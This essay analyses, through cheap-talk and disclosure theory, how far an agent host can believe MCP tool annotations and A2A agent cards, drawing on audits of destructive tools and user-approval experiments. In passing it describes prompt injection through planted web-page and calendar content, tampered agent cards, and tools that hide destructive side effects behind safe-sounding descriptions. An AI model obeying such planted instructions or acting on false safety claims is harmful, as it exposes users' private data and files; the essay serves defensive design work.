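# When to believe what a tool server says about its own tools: cheap talk and disclosure theory applied to agent tool metadata

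## What a tool server declares and what the host must decide

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions such as searching a database, sending a message or deleting a file. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request that names a tool and gives the tool's inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. Often a third party wrote the tool, and the agent's software has only that party's description of what the tool does. The software must decide whether to act on that description, for instance by letting a supposedly harmless tool run without asking the user first. Since the early 1980s, economists have used models of "cheap talk" and "voluntary disclosure" to study the more general problem of when to believe someone who knows more than the listener and may want something different.

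The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. At the release of the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. (Downloads include automated rebuilds, so the number of people involved is far smaller.)

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The *host* is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model, enforces security policy and handles user consent. A *server* is a program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. *Clients* are small connectors inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. The specification often uses "client" where the host makes the decision. Because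 the two ship as one application, "host" refers to both here.

Two of the protocol's design principles mean that the host has to do the judging. Servers should be extremely easy to build and hosts should do the complicated work, so almost anyone can publish a server. No server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so only the host knows which tools are in use together.

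### One call, from the tool list to execution

The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) uses a weather lookup as its example. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with an entry for each tool. The example entry contains a name (`get_weather`), a display title, a one-line description, and a schema defining the inputs the tool accepts (here, a single string called `location`). The reply also includes an expiry hint, five minutes in the example, so that the host can store the list and reuse it.

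The host gives the model these entries. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` and fills in the location. The client sends a `tools/call` request with that name and input, and the server runs whatever code it has assigned to that name and returns a line of text, "72°F, partly cloudy". The host passes the text to the model, which writes the answer.

The host can intervene after the model chooses a tool and before the client sends `tools/call`. It can let the call through or show the user a dialog and wait for approval. Here, "prompt" means that request for approval, not the text a user types to a model. Once the client sends the call, the server's code runs, and nothing in the protocol forces that code to match the tool's entry in the list. The operator of a remote server can also change the code later without changing the entry.

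In the overview of the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. Read literally, this means a prompt before every call, although a host might argue that consent given once, at installation, covers later calls. The July 2026 page on tools is less strict. It states that there SHOULD always be a human able to deny a call and that clients SHOULD prompt on "sensitive operations", where the capitalised SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The host therefore has to decide which operations are sensitive. For a tool that somebody else wrote, the most readily available information for that decision is what the server declares about the tool.

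### The four hints and their defaults

That account has two parts. The description is free text that hosts can pass to the model to help it choose among tools. The *annotations* are machine-readable fields for the host's own code. They were added in the specification's 26 March 2025 revision and consist of a display title and four true-or-false fields. The table follows the definitions in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of Python types generated from the schema for the current revision. The examples of host behaviour in the last column come from the Model Context Protocol blog.

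| Annotation | If true | If false | Default | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | false | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | A repeat may have further effects | false | Retry after a failure |
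| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | Its domain is closed, as a memory tool's is | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The second and third rows matter only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing has nothing to destroy or repeat. The settings that matter most for reducing a host's prompts are `readOnlyHint` set to true and `destructiveHint` set to false. Either one, or a sentence in the description to the same effect, is a *safe claim*.

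Every hint defaults to its pessimistic value. If a server leaves the hints out, as many do, the host is supposed to assume that the tool modifies things, may destroy them, has a new effect each time it is called and reaches the outside world. None of the sample tools on the specification's page carries any of the four hints, so a host that follows the defaults has to treat even `calculate_sum`, which adds two numbers, as potentially destructive.

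Hosts use `readOnlyHint` differently. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, shows a confirmation dialog for every tool except those marked read-only. Anthropic's Claude Code uses the same flag to decide which tools may run in parallel, and ChatGPT's developer mode uses it to label each tool READ or WRITE. A false read-only flag is most dangerous in VS Code Copilot, because it removes the only step at which a person would have seen the call.

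Even an accurate annotation can give a host a poor idea of the risk. A tool that searches a user's email changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is correct. But the same session may also have a tool that fetches web pages and one that sends messages. Together, these tools provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison has called the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who plants instructions in a web page may get the model to read the private mail and send it elsewhere, because models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in what they read. The Model Context Protocol blog describes a demonstration with similar parts, in which researchers used a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

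The four hints describe tools one at a time, so they cannot express this. Dumbris points out that none of them marks access to sensitive data, and that `openWorldHint` does not distinguish taking in outside content from sending data out. A Model Context Protocol interest group has six proposals for changing the annotations before it, but it can only make recommendations. These limitations would remain even if every server told the truth. Theories of communication apply to a different problem, that a server's claim may be false.

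### The dispute over flags that nobody can trust

The specification addresses false claims in one sentence: clients MUST consider tool annotations "to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". A note in the type definitions adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The July 2026 revision reworked much of the protocol, but the list of changes published with it includes none to the tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

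The page on tools gives no test for which servers count as trusted, a gap that goes back to the review of the original proposal. Dumbris credits that proposal to Basil Hosmer, then at Anthropic. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title and especially the fields that describe what a tool does.

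The specification ended up with a compromise. As the Model Context Protocol blog describes it, every field is a hint, hosts must treat hints as untrusted by default, and each host decides how much weight a hint deserves given what it knows about the server.

This works at the two extremes. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their annotations, and still needs them, because knowing that a colleague is honest isn't enough to work out which of the colleague's forty tools delete records. A host should disregard anything declared by a server known to be malicious. Most of the difficulty is with servers in between, such as one that a user found online last week and about which little is known. In practice, according to the same blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed and draw no further distinctions.

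Hosmer's rule is safe, but it discards some information if developers of harmless tools set `readOnlyHint` to true more often than developers of harmful ones do. In that case, a host that ignores the flag will interrupt users more than it needs to. But the pattern may not last once hosts start skipping prompts for tools with the flag, because developers of harmful tools will then have a new reason to set it. So Spahr-Summers's question can't be answered from the flag alone. The answer also depends on what the people who run servers want, and on what happens to them when a claim turns out to be false.

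The blog advises client developers to base their safety guarantees on deterministic controls, such as limits on network access or a sandbox (a closed environment in which a program can reach only what the host allows). Where such a control is available and covers the harm in question, the host has little need to believe what the server declares. Such controls help much less with a remote server that holds the user's data, because the deletion would happen on a machine that the host does not control.

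### Agent cards

Agents, like tools, can come with self-descriptions. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another, and each agent describes itself in an *agent card*. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes the card as a file at a fixed web address with 14 fields, eight of them required, including a name, a description and a list of skills in free text. The delegating agent, called the orchestrator, fetches the card, places its text in front of a language model and decides whether to use that agent, all without human review. A false card can therefore get its author the task, whereas a false MCP annotation mainly affects whether a user gets to see a call. Public cards are still rare. The paper reports collecting 310 from a probe of 36.1 million internet domains.

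A2A also allows a card to carry a cryptographic signature, which the four MCP hints lack. AG2's *Card Signing*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, explains that someone who alters or replaces a card on its way to the client could direct calls to a different machine or remove a login requirement. Checking the signature rules this out, provided the client knows whose key to expect. In AG2, signing and checking are both optional and independent of each other.

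Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a legitimately published and correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. If a firm signs the sentence "this agent never stores your data", the reader learns that the firm wrote the sentence, but not whether it is true. The signature is still useful because it gives a host or a regulator someone to hold responsible.

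### Sender, receiver and type

Game theory has standard terms for such situations, which renting a flat can illustrate. Suppose a tenant views a flat at noon. The landlord knows whether the street is loud at night, but the tenant does not. The landlord is the *sender* and the tenant is the *receiver*. The sender's *type* is the fact that only the sender knows, so a landlord with a loud flat and a landlord with a quiet one are two types. The *message* is whatever the landlord says about noise. The tenant then either signs at once or gives up an evening to come back at eleven and listen.

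An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Each type of landlord says what serves that type best given how tenants respond, and tenants respond in the way that serves them best given what each type of landlord tends to say. Tenants' beliefs must also be consistent with the landlords' strategies, so a tenant who hears "quiet" judges the chance of a loud street by how often each type of landlord uses the word.

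Suppose three flats in ten are loud. If all the landlords say "quiet", a tenant who hears the word still faces a three in ten chance of a loud flat. This is *pooling*, and a tenant who sleeps lightly will come back at night to check. If landlords with loud flats say "lively" and only the others say "quiet", the outcome is *separating*, and a tenant who hears "quiet" can sign without checking. In a mixed outcome, some landlords with loud flats also say "quiet", so hearing the word lowers the chance of a loud flat but not to zero.

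Separation, in which landlords of quiet and noisy flats describe them differently, lasts only if landlords of noisy flats have a reason to tell the truth. A landlord has such a reason if he loses money on an empty flat whenever a sleepless tenant moves out after a month. If he cares only about getting the lease signed, he will call a noisy flat "quiet" as soon as tenants begin to act on the word.

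For tools, the sender is the server, or more precisely the person or firm behind it, and the receiver is the host. The type is how the tool behaves, and the message is the annotation or description. Prompting the user corresponds to the tenant's second visit, at night, when the tenant can hear the street. It is a weaker check because the dialog typically shows the tool's name and the inputs about to be sent, and the user may be unable to tell from these what the code will do with the inputs.

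Economists' models of these situations fall into two families. In models of *cheap talk*, any type of sender can send any message without penalty, so a landlord with a loud flat can say "quiet" as easily as anyone else. In models of *voluntary disclosure*, the sender may stay silent but cannot lie. The landlord can show the city's noise measurements or withhold them, but cannot forge them.

An MCP annotation is currently cheap talk, because a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true as easily on a tool that deletes files as on one that only reads them. An agent card signed by its own author is much the same, except that the signature identifies who made the claims. A test report signed by an independent laboratory that had examined the tool would come closer to what disclosure theory assumes, since the server's operator could withhold an unfavorable report but could not write a favorable one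 itself.

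## How believable a safe claim must be before a prompt can be skipped

When the model calls a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true`, the host can either prompt the user or let the call run. A prompt has a cost, k, which the user pays in time and attention whether or not the tool is harmful. Skipping it costs nothing if the tool is harmless and H if it is harmful. Let p be the chance that the tool is harmful, given what the server has declared about it. Skipping then costs p × H on average, and the host should skip the prompt only if that is less than k:

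p < k / H

Doctors reason the same way when they must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis, and a host's prompt corresponds to the treatment. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have the same expected value.

k has to include the loss from calls that people should have allowed but refused when prompted. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval request turned down about one legitimate request in twelve. H has to be an average over unapproved calls, because users often want a delete tool to delete something, and most unapproved calls to it may do no damage. If deleting the wrong records causes a loss of 4,000 and one call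 in twenty does so, H is 200.

The running example is a host with k = 1 and H = 200. If a prompt takes ten seconds of someone's attention, H is a little over half an hour of repair work, which is modest for lost data. The threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. The example also assumes that one tool in ten is harmful, so q, the chance of harm before the host looks at any claim, is 10%. Without a claim, skipping the prompt means an average loss of 20, compared with 1 for prompting, so the host should prompt. To justify skipping the prompt, a safe claim would have to lower the chance of harm from 10% to below 0.5%.

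### The false-safe ratio

How far a claim lowers the chance of harm depends on which tools make it. Picture 1,000 tools, of which 100 are harmful. If 720 of the 900 harmless tools make a safe claim and 20 of the harmful ones do too, a host that sees the claim is looking at one of 740 tools, and 2.7% of those are harmful. Now halve both rates, so that 360 harmless tools and 10 harmful ones make the claim. The share of harmful tools among them is still 2.7%. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, and this is the *false-safe ratio*, r:

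r = share of harmful tools that make a safe claim / share of harmless tools that make one

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the result for any q. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

odds of harm after the claim = odds of harm before the claim × r

In the example, the odds that the tool is harmful start at 1 to 9. The rates above were 20% and 80%, so r is 0.25 and the odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability of 2.7%, as before. If r is 1, harmful and harmless tools make the claim equally often, so the odds don't change and the host should ignore the claim. If r is above 1, the claim should make the host more suspicious.

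In medicine, this quantity is called the negative likelihood ratio. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* defines it as how much more likely a negative test result is among people with a condition than among people without it. According to *Likelihood ratios*, the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is, so a doctor can combine it with whatever prior probability suits the patient. A host can combine r and q in the same way, but it can be less confident that r will stay constant, because developers may label their tools differently once hosts act on the labels.

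Putting the threshold into the odds formula gives the largest r at which the host may skip the prompt:

r ≤ k / (H − k) × (1 − q) / q

In the running example this comes to about 0.045. Even if all 900 harmless tools make the claim, no more than 4 of the 100 harmful ones can make it. A ratio of 0.045 is demanding by medical standards, since *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* puts any ratio below 0.1 in its strongest band, where a negative result makes disease very unlikely.

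How believable a safe claim must be depends heavily on the stakes and the initial suspicion. The table shows the largest acceptable r with k fixed at 1.

| Chance of harm before the claim (q) | H = 20 | H = 200 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no claim needed | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 3% | no claim needed | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |

If each prompt takes ten seconds, H = 20 is about three minutes of repair and H = 2,000 is most of a working day. Where the harm is small and rare, the host can skip the prompt whatever the server declares. At the opposite corner of the table, the host can skip it only if harmless tools make the claim at at least 500 times the rate that harmful ones do, and it is hard to imagine a voluntary label that reliable. A single setting that marks a server as trusted or untrusted can't reflect this range, because the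 same annotation from the same server could be good enough for a tool that edits scratch notes and far too weak for one that can access payroll. The host often has some idea of H, since it may know which files and accounts the user has connected, so its main uncertainty is about r.

### What registered servers declare, and what hosts do about it

The best evidence on r comes from research on a related question, whether a person sees a destructive call before it runs. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) answered that question in *When Neither Side Confirms* by reading the source code of servers and hosts. They count a tool as destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

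The researchers sampled 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible server code repositories in the official MCP registry, taking the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on verbs such as "delete" or "send" in the tool's name, destructive annotations, warnings in the description and confirmation steps in the code. The researchers then drew 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies labelled each tool using its code, and a third model settled disagreements. This process identified 269 destructive tools. Two people also labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure whether a tool was destructive in 56 cases and agreed with the models in 51 of those. In the other five, the models had labelled the tool destructive, but the people judged its action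 reversible or harmless.

Servers themselves seldom protect the user. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), and 70% also lack a destructive annotation. Another 8.9% ask for a confirmation that the model can supply itself by setting a flag. MCP's *elicitation* mechanism lets a server ask the host to put a question to the user, but few servers use it. Of the 168 tools in the sample that use elicitation by default before a destructive action, 130 can still run without a human answer if the host cannot relay the question.

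Hosts mostly don't ask either. Yao and colleagues traced what happens by default to an ordinary tool call in 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them software kits for building agents:

- 7 prompt before ordinary calls, among them VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed.
- 32 have no approval step, including 16 of the applications and all 16 kits.
- 1, Codex CLI, decides from the annotations. It skips the prompt if a tool declares itself read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world.
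- 1, Qwen Code, leaves the decision to a language model that classifies the call.

In the 39 hosts other than Codex CLI and Qwen Code, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. The hosts that prompted did so anyway, and the rest let the call through. So the question of how far to believe a destructive label hardly arises in most open-source hosts at present. (For the kits this is partly by design, since 12 of the 16 offer an approval option or a hook that the application's developer can switch on.)

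The researchers then paired every destructive tool with every host. By default, the tool could run without human approval in 60.7% of the pairs with applications and 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts. Including seven closed-source applications, which they coded from documentation, lowered the figure for applications to 47.5%. They also calculated what would happen under other defaults. In the table, the first figure is for applications and the second is for all hosts, and "harmless" means that the program had flagged the tool but the closer reading found it not destructive.

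| Default | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% / 74.9% | 32.5% / 19.9% |
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% / 69.1% | 35.2% / 23.7% |
| Every host prompts unless the server has annotated the tool as safe | 5.4% / 5.4% | 82.6% / 82.4% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run without a human answer | 0% / 0% | 32.5% / 19.9% |

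The last default looks perfect only if refusals are ignored, because the server would refuse 71.0% of destructive pairs with applications and 79.4% with all hosts, mostly because the host cannot relay the question. The third row is therefore more interesting. It is close to MCP's own pessimistic defaults and would stop nearly all unapproved destructive calls, but it would also interrupt the user for more than four in five harmless tools.

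The 5.4% figure is probably too low for tools in general. Yao and colleagues listed all 1,519 tools in 40 of the repositories and found 319 destructive ones, of which their program had flagged only 54. When they added such overlooked tools, the unapproved share for all hosts rose to 10.6%, which is a lower bound because they had to assume that tools the program never found carry no annotation.

The same audit gives a rough idea of q. About 21% of the tools in those 40 repositories were destructive, without weighting for how the researchers sampled the repositories. That is twice the figure in the running example, and at q = 20% the largest acceptable r would be 0.020.

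### A rough estimate of r

Yao and colleagues do not compute a false-safe ratio, but it can be calculated from two rates in the third row of their table. If every host prompted unless a tool carried a safe annotation, the 5.4% of destructive tools with a safe claim would run without a prompt. So would the harmless tools with a safe claim, which for applications are 17.4%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r of roughly 0.31.

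At q = 10%, this moves the odds of harm from 1:9 to about 1:29, so the chance of harm after a safe claim is about 3.3%, a third of what it was. In the medical bands, the claim would count as moderate evidence, a little weaker than the worked example in *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, which has a ratio of 0.26. But 3.3% is more than six times the 0.5% threshold, so the host in the running example should still prompt.

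The estimate is crude and could be off in either direction. The program had flagged all the harmless tools behind the 17.4% as destructive. Ordinary harmless tools, with names that start with "get" or "list", may well carry `readOnlyHint: true` more often, which would make r lower. But the destructive tools that the program missed seem to carry safe claims more often than the ones it flagged, which would make r higher. The figures also count pairs of hosts and tools, so a tool that thousands of people call every day gets no extra weight.

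Some of the 5.4% may be true. A tool that sends an email arguably makes only additive updates, so its developer could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false. Yao and colleagues still count the tool as destructive because nobody can unsend the message. The harm matters more to the host's decision than the developer's honesty, so the tool belongs in the numerator of r if an unwanted email is one of the harms the host wants to prevent. A host can avoid part of this problem by skipping prompts only for read-only claims, as Yao and colleagues suggest, but it will then prompt more often.

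A second dataset helps estimate the denominator. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool lists of 9,234 remote servers in the official registry and received 98,291 tools from 4,838 of them. They called none of the tools, so they know what the servers declare but not whether it is true. One publisher accounts for 45.0% of the tools and fills in all four hints on each. Without that publisher, their figures imply that at least 34.5% of tools carry a safe claim, with 26.0% declared read-only and another 8.5% declared non-destructive. Including it raises that minimum to 62.6%.

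If one tool in ten in this census is harmful, these totals give an approximate rate for the harmless ones, which can stand in for the 17.4%:

| Harmful tools that make a safe claim | Harmless tools that make one | r | Chance of harm after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% (Yao and colleagues, flagged tools) | 17.4% (same study) | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| 10.6% (same study, overlooked tools added) | 37% (Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher) | 0.29 | 3.1% |
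| 5.4% | 38% (same census, without the largest publisher) | 0.14 | 1.6% |
| 5.4% | 69% (same census, all tools) | 0.08 | 0.9% |

The last three rows combine two different populations of servers and deserve little weight individually, but r is above 0.045 in all of them. The bottom row is the least believable because it depends on the large publisher, which gives most of its tools the same set of hints. When a publisher applies a template without looking at each tool, its harmful tools get the same label as the rest, so r within its catalogue is close to 1.

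Persuading more developers of harmless tools to label them would lower r, but not enough to meet the threshold in the running example. If every harmless tool had a safe label and the harmful ones kept theirs at 5.4%, r would be 0.054, which is still slightly too high. The rate of safe claims among harmful tools has to fall as well. Better coverage would still avoid many prompts when the host has other grounds for trust, and there is plenty of room for it. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, launched a random sample of 400 locally installed servers, got 195 of them to run, and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools carried no annotation.

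The host can also look for more evidence. *Likelihood ratios* explains that, for a series of medical tests, you multiply the starting odds by each test's ratio in turn. A host with an annotation at r = 0.31 would need a second signal with a ratio of about 0.15 to get under 0.045. The multiplication works only if the two signals go wrong for different reasons. A sentence in the description that calls the tool read-only doesn't meet this condition, because the same developer wrote the sentence and set the flag.

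### When people approve harmful calls anyway

The 0.5% threshold assumes that a user who sees a harmful call will stop it. If users stop only a share c of harmful calls, a prompt averts c × H instead of H, and the threshold rises to k / (c × H). Several experiments from 2026 suggest that c is well below 1.

The largest study is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, at some point in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe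 requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the most effective design tested.

| Experiment | Harmful requests that people stopped | Threshold for skipping | Largest acceptable r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (assumption) | 100% | 0.5% | 0.045 |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, best design | 75.8% | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 59.7% | 0.8% | 0.08 |
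| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 1.1% | 0.10 |
| Anthropic | 13.6% | 3.7% | 0.34 |

If Anthropic's figure is right, an r of 0.31 is just low enough for the host to skip the prompt. That is because the prompt is worth so little, not because the claim has become more believable. But the figure calls for caution, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, and because Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing permission requests with an automated check. Under the other experiments' figures, 0.31 is three to five times too high to skip the prompt.

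Anthropic's data also show that prompts become less effective as a session goes on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. At 5%, the threshold in the running example is 10%, the same as q, so prompting only just breaks even for a tool that makes no claim. k doesn't include the effect of each needless prompt on later ones. If a host interrupted users for 82% of harmless tools, they would soon stop reading the prompts. Claims good enough to let the host skip those prompts would make the remaining ones more effective.

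The automated check blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment without involving the user. If a check like this is a twentieth as burdensome as a prompt, the threshold for skipping it is about 0.03%, which no plausible annotation would meet. But the dangerous commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous. When a tool runs on somebody else's server, an automated reviewer has little more information than a person does.

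### Honest error

The argument so far doesn't depend on why harmful tools carry safe claims. If nobody lies, the numerator of r is the share of harmful tools whose developers call them safe by mistake. The denominator can't exceed 100%, so r can't be lower than that share. In the running example, honest developers of harmful tools would have to label them correctly more than 95% of the time, even if every harmless tool carried a safe claim. If only half did, those developers would have to be right nearly 98% of the time.

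Existing descriptions suggest that this is a lot to ask. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tseen descriptions with code for tools from 2,214 Python servers. Of the 19,200 description-code pairs they extracted, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. They found mismatches in 1,907 pairs, or 11.20% of those checked and 9.93% of the total. At least one mismatch appeared in 775 servers (35%).

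There was too much code to read by hand, so a program called DCIChecker automates the comparison. It first locates each tool in the source code and collects the text a model would see (the name, input schema and description). It then collects the function that runs when the tool is called, the project's own helper functions up to three layers deep, and any sensitive operations such as network requests or file deletions. A language model compares the text with the code twice, once to answer whether they are consistent and once to answer whether they are inconsistent. If the two answers conflict, the model makes a third pass to decide between them.

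Asking both questions makes a large difference. The researchers checked 400 results by hand. With only the first question, the model found 47.21% of the real mismatches, because it tended to accept a description unless the conflict was obvious. With only the second, it found all of them, but only 78.80% of the mismatches it reported were real. The full procedure found 97.46% of the real mismatches (recall), and 96.00% of the mismatches it reported were real (precision).

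The recall figure somewhat overstates the program's performance, because half of the 400 pairs checked were ones it had reported as mismatches, and such pairs are only about a ninth of the total. Among the 200 pairs it had passed as consistent, the researchers found five mismatches. If the same rate holds for all 15,123 pairs it passed, the program missed nearly 400 mismatches, its recall across the whole collection is closer to 83%, and about 13% of all pairs contain a mismatch. Five cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the published 9.93% is more likely too low than too high.

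Most mismatches would not mislead a host about safety. Shi and colleagues classify 75.2% of them as mismatched functionality, where a tool does more than its description states, less, or something else, or the description is too vague to tell. The most common kind, at 35.4% of all mismatches, is a description that includes a feature the code lacks. Often the result is a failed task, as when an agent asks for a weather forecast and the tool looks up exchange rates. It is worse when the missing feature is a safeguard. According to its description, one tool in the collection required the user's explicit approval before submitting an order to a currency exchange, but its code submitted the order straight away. Another was described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but it ran any query it was given and saved the changes.

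The other 24.8% are undeclared side effects. These include heavy use of resources, lasting changes to files or settings, and data sent to outsiders. One tool claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an external service. Another was supposed only to save generated code to a file but also changed the file's permissions.

That 24.8% comes to about 473 tools. If 10% of the 17,030 tools are harmful, as in the running example, that makes 1,703. With r limited to 0.045, at most 77 of those could pass for safe, even if every harmless tool made a safe claim. That limit would be reached if about one in six of the 473 did serious damage behind a harmless-sounding description. Shi and colleagues did not measure how serious the effects were, and they studied descriptions, not annotations. A developer who has to choose true or false for `readOnlyHint` might take more care than one writing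 a sentence, or might just copy the flag from the tool above.

Some of these mismatches may be deliberate, and Shi and colleagues avoid attributing motives, but many have ordinary explanations. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they mean to add later. One of the common Python kits takes the description from the comment at the top of a function, which the programmer may have written for colleagues, not for an agent deciding whether to call the tool. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found similar carelessness among 10,831 servers. In 3,449 of them, the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, one of the inputs that a tool accepts. They call the pattern "code-first, description-last". Few people would gain from misdescribing a parameter, since the most likely effect is that the tool fails.

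The mistakes are also unevenly spread. In Shi and colleagues' collection, 183 servers, about 8% of the total, have three or more mismatches each and account for 60% of all mismatches. A host that knew which servers these were could ignore their claims and rely more on the other servers' claims. It would have to learn this from someone who had compared the descriptions with the code, because an inaccurate description can read just as well as an accurate one.

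## Whether the server's interests allow a bare claim to inform

Honest mistakes set a minimum for the false-safe ratio, r. How far r rises above that minimum depends on what each server's *operator*, the person or firm that decides what its annotations claim, wants the host to do. An operator whose tool can delete the wrong records may want the host to ask for confirmation, since that can stop a mistaken call. An operator who earns money on every call, or who wrote the tool to steal data, would rather the host never asked.

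### An operator who wants slightly more freedom than the host would grant

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a free and unverifiable message can convey when the two sides want nearly the same thing. Economists usually call their theory the Crawford-Sobel model. Its simplest version, applied to tools, has four parts:

- The type, x, is a number from 0 to 1 for how safe the tool is. The operator knows x. The host knows only that every value is equally likely.
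- The operator sends the host any message it likes, at no cost.
- The host chooses an action, y, also from 0 to 1, for how much freedom the tool gets. At 0 it prompts before every call, and at 1 it lets every call run. Its loss is (y − x)², so it would choose y = x if it knew x.
- The operator's loss is (y − x − b)², so the operator would like y = x + b. The gap b is the operator's bias.

With b = 0.1, the operator of a tool with a safety of 0.4 wants it to have a freedom of 0.5. Operators of dangerous tools still want tight control, but slightly looser than the host would choose.

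Even this small disagreement makes exact reports unreliable. If the host believed every number, the operator of the 0.4 tool would report 0.5. The host would learn to subtract 0.1, operators would exaggerate more to compensate, and soon the numbers would carry very little information. Coarser reports are more reliable. If operators state only which of a few ranges x lies in, the smallest possible exaggeration is a jump to the next range, which may give the tool more freedom than even its operator wants.

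To find the ranges, call the cut-offs between them t₁, t₂ and so on. A host that hears "between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ" does best by choosing the midpoint. An operator whose tool sits exactly on a cut-off has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, because otherwise operators just to one side of it would switch. That operator's ideal, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

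tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the same steps with the bias pointing the other way, so there the ranges get narrower towards the top. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it and the theorem stands.)

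The table gives the most informative outcome for several values of b. The host's average loss is the average of (y − x)².

| Bias (b) | Ranges | Cut-offs | Freedom the host grants in each range | Host's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | exactly x | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |

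At b = 0.05, three ranges pass the test because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 is 0.6, but four give 1.2 and fail. The lowest range is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, wide, and the next is 0.2 wider.

At b = 0.1 only two ranges are possible, in effect "dangerous" and "safe". An operator whose tool is at 0.2 wants it to have a freedom of 0.3. Telling the truth gets the tool 0.15 and lying gets it 0.65. The operator tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to what it wants. An operator whose tool is at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

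At b = 0.25, the lower of two ranges would have zero width, so the host learns nothing from the server's claim, even though both sides still agree that safer tools should have more freedom.

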